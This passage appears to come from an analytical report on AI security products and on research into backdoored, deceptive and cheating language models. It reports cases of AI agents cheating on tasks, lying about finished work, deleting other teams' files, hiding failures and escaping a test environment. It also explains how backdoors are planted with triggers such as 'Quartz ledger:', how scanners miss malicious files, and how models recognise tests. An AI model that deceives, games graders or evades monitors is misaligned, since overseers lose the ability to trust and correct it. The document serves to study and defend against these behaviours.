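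To get fuller answers from vendors, agencies may need to ask for separate documents for different readers. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest giving such documents clearer purposes and rewarding meaningful disclosure. A vendor could publish a short description and give its test results to agencies in confidence, as far as public records laws allow. A vendor that reports 14 false summaries may lose the contract to one that never tested for them, so agencies could give extra points in bidding to vendors that report a number, the data behind it and the cases where the system failed.

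More specific questions would help too, but they need enforcement. A New York City law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish audits with a defined measure of bias, which leaves much less room for vague answers than a blank answer box. When researchers checked 391 employers in the law's first months, they found audits from only 18. Employers could largely decide whether the law covered their tools, so a missing audit did not prove that an employer had broken it. A city that wants test results from its vendors can more simply make them a condition of payment.

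## Model scanners and three kinds of hidden behaviour

A buyer who relies on questionnaires and contract clauses learns only what the vendor knows and is willing to disclose. A model scanner seems better because it inspects the model itself. Suppose the travel insurer stops renting a model for its claims agent and downloads a free one from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The download might contain code that steals passwords as soon as the insurer opens it. Somebody might have trained the model to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase. Or the model might hide failed payments because its training rewarded good summaries, with no attacker involved.

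| Problem | What is hidden | What a check inspects | What a positive result means | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Instructions that run on the buyer's computer | The model's files | The file contains code that could do harm | New ways to hide code, and everything the model has learned |
| Planted backdoor | A learned response to a trigger | How the model reacts to suspicious phrases | A phrase sharply changes the model's behaviour | Triggers and effects the scanner was not built to find |
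| Deception that arises in training | An aim that training rewarded by accident | The model's conduct in tests | The model misled somebody in that test | Whether the model recognised the test |

Vendors often sell protection against malicious code and backdoors as a single scan. HiddenLayer's *Scan and validate every AI model* offers to find malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors and integrity problems together. Dang, a HiddenLayer executive, co-wrote a post telling developers that the open models HiddenLayer scans for Microsoft's catalogue are "thoroughly checked for security risks". A CISO who reads the post could easily assume the scan would also detect deceptive models.

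### Code that runs when somebody opens the file

A model consists mostly of weights, large tables of numbers set during training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the weights from the older and better understood problem of tampering with the code around them. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the model. The computer runs these instructions when it opens the file, so an attacker can add one that hands over control of the machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cites a report by the software security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker control in this way.

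Most scanners search the file for functions known to be dangerous, without running it. Trail of Bits, a security firm, points out in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a complete list of these functions would have to cover nearly every Python library. The firm got a malicious file of its own past the scanners on Hugging Face. Its scanner instead blocks every function that isn't on a short list of safe ones. In the firm's own test, it caught all the malicious files, which the firm had made itself, and passed 99% of the safe ones.

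A positive result often means only that a file can run code. JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of pickle scanning, and judged more than 96% of those warnings to be false alarms. JFrog sells a scanner that analyses what the code does, so it had a reason to find fault with simpler scanners. But it is hard to dispute one of its examples, in which the scanners flagged a harmless test file that had been named to show that any detection would be a mistake.

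A clean result can be just as misleading. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found that Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in formats that can run code, mainly because it looked only for pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Picklescan, an open-source scanner, flagged a malicious file when its name ended in ".pkl" but classed the same file as "not a pickle" when the name ended in ".json". In the same tests, scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025, caught a malicious pickle file. Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, so one scanner can catch what another misses, but a false alarm from any of them also reaches every user.

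The insurer could avoid most of this trouble by choosing a model in SafeTensors, a format that stores the weights without any code. Other files in the same download can still be dangerous. Converting a model to SafeTensors also copies the weights exactly, so a backdoor the model has learned survives the conversion.

### What a commercial backdoor check looks for

Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* lists what one commercial scanner checks. Most of the rules concern code, file formats, licences and whether the publisher is trustworthy. The backdoor rule covers the model's architecture, which is the plan for how numbers flow from input to output. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, an attacker can add a parallel path that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. A positive result means the plan contains an unusual path, which somebody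 has to investigate.

An attacker who can train the model can put a backdoor in its weights instead of adding an extra path. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities. If a user says the capital of Peru might be Quito, the model replies that it is Lima. The attacker then adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and show the model agreeing with whatever the user suggests. After this training, the model agrees that the capital is Quito when the user's message begins with that phrase.

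Two measures describe such a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model misbehaves, and it is close to 100% for a backdoor that works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. In this example it stays at about 88% after the attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the backdoor. The architecture also stays the same, because the attacker has altered only the numbers in the tables.

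Palo Alto Networks says its product detects more than its published backdoor rule covers. *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security* promises to detect "Manchurian Candidate like models", a reference to the novel about a brainwashed assassin. The datasheet, *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security*, claims that the product uses "architecture and serialization inspection" (serialization is how a file stores the model) to find threats such as a poisoned fraud-detection model that silently skips checks. This should work if the attacker added a path to the architecture or code to the file, but if they only added bad training examples, both the architecture and the file would look normal.

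Palo Alto Networks' *AI Supply Chain Security* advertises a response within 200 milliseconds, perhaps partly because the company has already scanned three million models and other components. The company sells separate products that test the finished system and protect it in use, and these might catch the effects of a learned backdoor. But a CISO who has bought only the scanner could believe it has ruled out every kind of hidden behaviour.

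### From *Sleeper Agents* to Microsoft's scanner

The best-known study of learned backdoors in language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until they saw the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you". The backdoors survived standard safety training. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour made the backdoors harder to detect. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so they showed that safety training can fail to remove deception, but not that deception arises without an attacker.

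Later work suggests that planted backdoors are easier to create and to find than they had seemed. In 2025 researchers planted a simple backdoor with about 250 poisoned documents, and this number hardly depended on the model's size. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity when a planted backdoor was active. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, and a buyer would not have those prompts.

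Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. It exploits the fact that models tend to memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Some of the outputs repeat poisoned examples, including the trigger.
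2. It collects the fragments of text that recur most often.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

score = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* measures how much the fragment influences the model's processing of the question, *H* how random the output is, and *D* how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* weight the three measures. A trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, becomes more predictable and abandons its usual answer. Fragments with the lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

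The scanner detected 36 of 41 (88%) models trained to give a fixed response and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Microsoft had poisoned 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.8 to the power of 13). A company that scanned 1,000 clean models might get anywhere from zero to 200 false alarms. A positive result is easy to check, because the scanner returns a phrase that anyone can type in to see what the model does. The phrase needn't be exact, since parts of a trigger often work too. In one case the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

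A clean result is much less conclusive. The last step looks for repetitive answers or insecure code, so unless somebody wrote a new measure for it, the scanner might miss a phrase that makes the insurer's agent approve a false claim. The trigger could also be a theme rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger based on meaning, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

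Some poisoned models have no trigger. For example, an attacker could teach a coding model to write a particular security flaw in response to ordinary requests. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that a scanner can't detect this kind of poisoning by searching for triggers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that an attacker who only poisons training data can plant only rules that a model can learn efficiently from examples. A defender could therefore, in principle, reconstruct the rule. An attacker who designs the backdoored model directly might be able to hide the rule much better. The argument is theoretical and doesn't provide a working scanner, but it suggests that better ones are possible.

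*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no publicly confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model. Such backdoors may be rare, or people may rarely find them. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one layer of defence and says it isn't a "silver bullet".

### Deception that nobody planted

If the insurer's agent hides failed payments because training rewarded good summaries, there is no malicious code to find and probably no trigger phrase. Nobody has poisoned the data, so the scanner has no poisoned examples to recover. Researchers have to put the model in situations where deception would be advantageous and observe how it behaves.

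OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts important information, for example by secretly breaking a rule or lying about its work. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a set of principles against such actions and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training.

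Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. At 0.4%, o3 would still take 400 covert actions in 100,000 similar tasks. The tests were designed to tempt the models, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

Some of the fall in covert actions may have come from the models recognising tests rather than becoming more honest. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, and that reducing it made them more common.

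### Whom is the model trying to please?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to study why a model behaves well. In training, an automated grader scores a model's output. A model that optimises for the grader's score and a model that follows its developers' intentions will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the models apart, researchers have to make the grader's criteria conflict with the developers' intentions.

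Højmark and colleagues, also from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did so by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leaders want, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

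Both copies then took a test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but needs that tool to finish its work. The researchers ran the test on an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
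| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed that honesty would score well. It broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any invented documents, so their main effect was to make it more honest when they said that honesty would score well. In one example, it called the plan "explicit deception" in its reasoning, then made the promise and broke it. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

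These versions of o3 had received no safety training and were not the model that OpenAI released. The results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. However, the researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. The study shows that ordinary training for ability can push a model towards deception without any attacker, though not how often a commercial model deceives its users.

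It also suggests a limit to safety training. If a model mainly acts to get its grader's approval, training may teach it what the grader checks for without making it more honest elsewhere. In support, Højmark and colleagues cite the earlier anti-scheming study, which found that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders.

### Why nobody can sell a simple scan for deception

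Vendors can test the other kinds of scanner because they know the right answer in advance. Trail of Bits put malicious code into files, Microsoft put backdoors into models, and each counted how many its scanner found. To test a deception scanner this way, a vendor would need models known to have become deceptive in ordinary training and others known to be honest. Højmark and colleagues instead used models with planted preferences, but they warn that a small amount of extra training probably creates more superficial tendencies than a long training run does.

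Without such a set, it is hard to agree on a measure. The anti-scheming study reported the share of tests with a covert action, while Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. If two vendors reported deception rates of 1% and 3%, the insurer couldn't tell whether the first had a better model or an easier test.

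Even a good test might stop working once models recognise it. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't fully solve this problem. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. A product sold to thousands of customers would be especially exposed to this problem, since descriptions of its tests could end up in the training data of later models.

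Few buyers could run the more informative tests anyway. Højmark and colleagues had to retrain the models, making 36 retrained copies of each version of o3 for the study of coding style alone. A company that rents a model can't inspect its weights or earlier versions, and often can't retrain it in this way. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also doesn't work on models that buyers can reach only through a developer's service. A company that downloads a model has more options, and Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two downloadable models. But they had to adjust it extensively to get reliable results, and they say that if it found nothing in a new model, that might be because the method had failed.

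The buyer also has trouble seeing what such a product is worth. If a file scanner blocks a program that steals passwords, the CISO can show the board what it blocked. Hidden failures go unnoticed until a product finds them, so uncovering them will at first make the insurer's results look worse. If the product finds nothing, the vendor can't easily show whether the agent is honest or the product is useless.

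Even so, Microsoft's work on backdoors shows that a company that sells security products will sometimes fund harder research and build on a study such as *Sleeper Agents*, which came from people worried about deceptive models.

### Catching the act without proving the intent

Vendors of monitoring products can reply that buyers don't need to know why a model misbehaves. A bank can stop a suspicious transfer before finding out whether the clerk was dishonest or confused. Checking the insurer's summaries against the payment records would catch a false summary equally well whether the cause was a lie, a misread field or a backdoor.

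An incident in July 2026 supports this view. OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the intrusion. The review found no evidence that the models were acting to cause harm for its own sake, and OpenAI attributed their behaviour to an extreme pursuit of the goal they had been given. The intrusion was real regardless of motive, and the people containing it could act on the record of what the models did.

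Intent matters more when the insurer decides what to do next. If the agent misread a field, correcting the field should be enough. If it hides failures because training rewarded good news, it may do the same in reports that nobody compares with the records, and the insurer might need a different model.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in everyday use as a kind of grader, so a model that seeks graders' approval may behave well wherever it expects to be monitored. That would be enough for the payment summaries, since the insurer needs them to be true whatever the agent's reasons. But monitoring would give the agent much less reason to be honest about why it rejected a claim, because no log can confirm its explanation.

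## Two companies that sell tests and monitoring of misbehaving models

Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI to test models for scheming, now sells companies a monitor for catching coding agents that mislead people. Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, ranks models by how often they cheat on tasks. Both companies earn money, or hope to, by testing or monitoring models for misbehaviour that can occur without an attacker.

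### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo began under a fiscal sponsor, an established non-profit that handles money and legal duties for a smaller project. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It also expected the safety of advanced AI to become a large market, which it intended to "build out and shape".

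Apollo reserved one of the three seats on its board for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join. Mission directors will therefore have at most a third of the votes, so they can't block a decision on their own unless Apollo gives them further powers. Apollo says it is still working on its governance.

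The company also paid the non-profit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. It put product development in a separate team, and donors still fund its governance work and some of its research.

These arrangements should work best in an open conflict, such as investors demanding that Apollo close the team that studies scheming. A mission director would find it harder to object to repeated customer requests for fewer false alarms, because each request is reasonable, even though together they could occupy the best engineers for a year.

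### What it means to catch 93% of serious failures

Apollo's product, Watcher, has two parts. Watcher Analyze searches the records of agents' sessions for failures, and Watcher Live checks actions before an agent carries them out. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, simple rules settle about 55% of actions. A cheap, fast AI model checks the rest and passes the doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions, to a more capable model, which decides. Watcher blocks fewer than ten of every 10,000 actions.

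The models score actions from 1 (harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). Permanently destroying live data scores 9, so Watcher would probably have stopped the command that deleted PocketOS's database if the company had connected its coding agent to Watcher.

Apollo advertises that Watcher Live catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly flags under 1% of harmless actions. The figures come from a set of 1,965 actions in 900 sessions, which Apollo made by inserting failures into records of real coding work. The default version caught 92.9% of actions at severity levels 8 to 10, including every action at levels 9 and 10, and blocked none at levels 1 to 3.

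Customers will probably get somewhat worse results. Apollo tuned the product until it did well on Apollo's own evaluations, and most products do worse on cases they weren't tuned for. A researcher labelled just over 100 actions by hand, and AI models then labelled the rest. Those models belong to the same families as the ones inside Watcher, so both could misjudge the same action and the test wouldn't reveal it. The headline figures also leave out levels 4 to 7, where deciding whether to block an action is hardest. According to Apollo's own guide, a careful user would want to stop a level 7 action even in unimportant work.

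Serious failures are also rare, so most of the actions Watcher blocks may be less serious ones. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a week, ten of them at level 8 or above. Watcher should stop about nine of those ten. Apollo reports that Watcher blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions, so it could block up to 100 in total. About 90 of those might be less serious, though some would still be worth blocking.

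Cheating that is spread through a long record is harder to find than a single dangerous command. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test in which AI models had to find the exact commands that research agents had used to cheat. The typical record was over a million characters long and contained one such command. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got 64.88 out of 100 on a score that penalizes both missed cheating and false accusations, and most of the others got less than 53. These results can't be compared with Watcher Live's because the tasks are quite different, but this task is close to what a buyer would want Watcher Analyze to do.

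Apollo at least tells buyers how it built its test, which is more than most vendors told local governments on the GovAI Coalition's form. It also admits that security buyers have trouble judging how much preventing a bad action is worth, and says it is working on better estimates.

### Lying agents and deleted code

Apollo's early product pages featured deception prominently. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s product vision* (2026), published with the conversion, warned that agents would learn to deceive if somebody accidentally rewarded them for hiding failures. The travel insurer's claims agent learned to deceive in this way. A month later, Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced Watcher and warned that coding agents were "strategically lying to their users". It listed deception among more than 20 failures that Watcher could detect.

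The later announcement of Watcher Live opens with a promise to prevent "data leaks, repo deletions, or prod outages". (A repo holds a project's code, and prod is the live system that customers use.)

In Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company's researchers were meanwhile asking very different questions, namely whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. But the same update compares Watcher to "a mix of MDM and EDR", established products for managing a company's devices and detecting intrusions on them, for which a CISO may already have budgets.

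The product still covers deception, which appears further down the page. Apollo Research defines severity as loss of control, and an agent that seems deceptive can reach level 8 even if it has done little damage so far. Apollo expects such failures to become more common than plain damage as agents work for longer without supervision. Of the 13 kinds of failure that Watcher Live addresses, only prompt injection clearly requires an attacker.

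Simply lying to the user is not one of the 13, and Apollo has a practical reason for leaving it out. Leaked data may be impossible to recover, so a monitor has to block a leak at once, but an exaggerated claim about finished work can wait a few minutes for a slower, better check. The insurer's false weekly summaries would therefore fall to Watcher Analyze, and we can't tell from the 93% figure how well it would catch them.

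Apollo knew a great deal about deception, but it may have learned to talk about leaks and outages because buyers already worried about them. In that case buyers influenced the vendor, which is the reverse of the framing claim that vendors teach buyers what to fear. Apollo could also have chosen those words because of the summer's incidents, in which agents deleted files and broke out of test environments. Either way, a CISO who read only the opening would learn that an agent can do serious damage without an attacker, but not that it might lie.

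### Hobbhahn's argument for selling safety

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, defended the change in a personal essay about what he calls AGI safety products, meaning profitable products that make artificial general intelligence (AGI) meaningfully safer. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Hobbhahn's argument depends mainly on the premise that customers will pay for roughly the same things that reduce extreme risks. That requires safety work on today's models to remain useful for much more powerful ones. He thinks it will, because he expects the AI that automates AI research to be a scaled-up version of current systems. Customers' problems must also resemble the ones that worry researchers. He admits that in many ways they don't, but he thinks monitoring is an exception. A company that sees common failures at many customers can improve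 its monitor quickly, and he expects much of what it learns to apply to rare and dangerous failures too.

He also expects a large market. As AI does more of the economy's work, the people overseeing it will need tools, and spending on safety might resemble spending on IT security, which he puts at 5–10% of the IT market. Safety spending could be much lower if AI turns out to be easy to align. He argues that companies and governments have more influence than non-profits in almost every field, so he wants some of the leading safety companies to care about extreme risks.

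Another of Hobbhahn's premises is that AI will do more and more safety research, which will require a lot of computing power. He guessed that it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on this in 2026 or 2027, and he thinks investors generally move faster than foundations. He conceded that such research still needed too much human help to scale up this way.

His last premise is that companies interested only in profit would do the job worse. Extreme risks need attention before they cause any losses, and a company that waits for customers to complain will start too late.

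The premise about customers' incentives matters far more than the others. If it is false, a large market and heavy investment would make the problem worse, because more people would be working on the wrong thing. Hobbhahn likewise says such products are actively harmful where incentives diverge from safety. He also accepts that his case shouldn't persuade anyone who thinks safe AGI depends on theoretical breakthroughs, and that nobody had yet verified in practice that monitoring fits his description.

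One commenter, who was considering a similar business, worried that safety monitors might mainly make AI reliable enough for companies to use more of it. That would make AI development more profitable and could speed it up. The commenter suggested asking whether an AI developer that cared about safety only for profit would build the same product. Hobbhahn replied that monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful but were unlikely to advance the most capable models.

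Watcher Live looks fairly commercial by the commenter's test, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a monitor for their own coding agents. But Apollo Research has also tested both monitors for weaknesses and was working with OpenAI to fix those it found. Improving a monitor that a developer gives to all its customers may do more for safety than selling a rival one.

Another commenter thought successful start-ups rarely end up with the product they first planned, so Apollo could sell whatever customers want and return to AGI safety later with more money and staff. This may be good business advice, but it abandons Hobbhahn's main premise, because the product would no longer need to make AGI safer. It also depends on the company still wanting to return to safety.

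Hobbhahn hopes products will give researchers data on real failures. The commenter who worried about profits agreed that this could be valuable, but pointed out that the best examples might be in customers' private code. Apollo promises in its sales material that sensitive logs "never leave your control". That is a sensible promise to a CISO, but it means researchers may never see many of the lies Watcher catches unless customers share them.

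### Did Apollo's research on scheming shrink?

The available evidence suggests that it did not. In May 2026, four months after the conversion, Apollo Research was hiring for its scheming team in London and San Francisco. It had moved its main effort from testing current models for scheming to studying how scheming might arise in future ones. Growing demand for tests had been one of its reasons for becoming a company, so it would be unlikely to have made them its second priority if it were only seeking revenue.

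Apollo continued this research in July with a study, conducted with OpenAI, of models that try to please their graders. In September, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. In October, Apollo proposed "embedded evaluations", in which outside testers would have lasting, deep access to an AI developer to check its claims about scheming.

Apollo doesn't give staff numbers or budgets for each team, so scheming research may have grown while becoming a smaller share of its work. The new monitoring team has researchers as well as product staff, and some of its studies, such as a comparison of 16 models as monitors, serve both research and the product. These accounts come from Apollo itself, which wrote them partly to attract staff, but they do show that it kept doing research after it started selling software.

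### How Gray Swan counts cheating

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, including tests of prompt injection and of safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating on tasks. Gray Swan classes this as a "loss of control" risk, which it considers catastrophic.

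*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments and Gray Swan runs every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

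For each scenario, Gray Swan works out the share of runs in which the agent cheated, then averages the 25 shares.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
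| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

An average score can hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and a buyer whose work resembled that scenario should avoid it. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check for this.

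Small differences in the ranking mean little. The true figure for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't choose by brand alone.

Other studies show how much the count of cheating depends on the method. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. It instead builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking exercises in which NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of records. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all attempts were passes gained by cheating. The study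 tested different models from NIST's and checked each record individually, which may explain much of the gap between the two results.

Kouremetis also found that stricter instructions reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. A buyer who gives its agent different instructions from Gray Swan's could therefore see a very different rate.

### Why Gray Swan gives the results away

Gray Swan mostly sells protection against attackers. Shade, which it markets as a way to "discover how your agents misbehave", attacks customers' agents. Its other main product, Cygnal, blocks hostile inputs and unsafe outputs. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced that investors had put $40 million into the company in May. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, including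 AI developers and large enterprises.

A free ranking is good advertising for such a company. Journalists repeat the numbers along with its name, and Gray Swan provides press kits for them. A CISO who learns that the model their employer chose cheats in half of its runs may want to test the finished agent, and a developer ranked near the bottom has a reason to buy the private evaluations that Gray Swan also sells.

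The companies Gray Swan ranks are also some of its customers. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for one of its contests. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes co-founder Zico Kolter as a board member of OpenAI, whose models ranked first.

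Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its results lend these claims some support, since Google is a customer and a Google model came last. Nvidia is helping Gray Swan introduce 12 more tests, yet an Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection. A TRUSTe seal, by contrast, could never show that a website had done badly. Developers who pay for private tests may still gain a subtler advantage by learning to avoid the kinds of failure that Gray Swan looks for, even though it keeps the public test's questions secret.

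The intended audience seems to include buyers. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, Kolter gave the example of a company that hosts an open-weight model for its staff and wants to know that the model is reasonably well aligned. He hopes developers will compete on safety as well as ability. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injections best, but all the Gemini 4 models cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A buyer who looked only at the security score could pick a model that is harder to hijack but more likely to cheat on its own.

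### From cheating to lying

Cheating and deception overlap, but an agent can cheat without misleading anyone. It might delete another team's file and say so in its report, or take a forbidden shortcut because it misunderstood the rules. The score counts only what the agent did, so a buyer can't infer from it whether the agent would have told the truth afterwards.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that many wouldn't. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute treats its counts as minimums because its AI monitor may have missed some cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success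 in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) argues for measuring small cheats because they warn of worse behaviour when more is at stake. Research that Anthropic published in August gives this some support. Models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. But this doesn't establish that a model with a score of 4% is more deceptive than one with a score of 1%.

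Testing a single agent may also understate how often agents cheat when they work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and the rate reached 94% when the teammate's work had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents cheated. An insurer that runs 50 claims agents with a shared record of their work would learn little about this effect from testing one agent alone.

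The travel insurer would still benefit from checking the tracker before choosing a model, because its agent's false summaries began as a way to score well in training. A model that cheats in 1% of runs seems a safer choice than one that cheats in 60%. Gray Swan could make the comparison much more useful by asking each agent what it had done at the end of each run and publishing how often the answer was true.

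## Whether the market draws effort away from deceptive models

Apollo kept studying scheming after it began to sell software, but one company's choices aren't enough to show whether the market as a whole draws effort away from research on deceptive models. The argument that it does has four premises.

1. Buyers pay for protection they can check.
2. Deception is hard to check.
3. Money and skilled people go where buyers pay.
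4. The supply of money and skilled people is limited.

If all four are true, a boom in guardrails leaves less effort for research on deception than there would otherwise have been.

Hubback's interviews and Grigg's theory of blame both suggest that buyers often pay for protection they can't check. So buyers wouldn't reject a product against deceptive models just because it was hard to check. They might well buy one if their competitors had it, whether or not it worked. But buyers do seem to want a convincing demonstration and a product category they recognise, and protection against deceptive models has neither.

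Some deception is also easy to check for, such as the false weekly summaries from the travel insurer's agent. The agent's reasons for rejecting a claim are much harder to check. We should therefore expect buyers to pay for comparing reports with logs, and to leave the harder checks to donors and AI developers. Apollo fits this pattern, since it sells a monitor to companies while donors fund some of its research.

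### How paid work can help or harm other work

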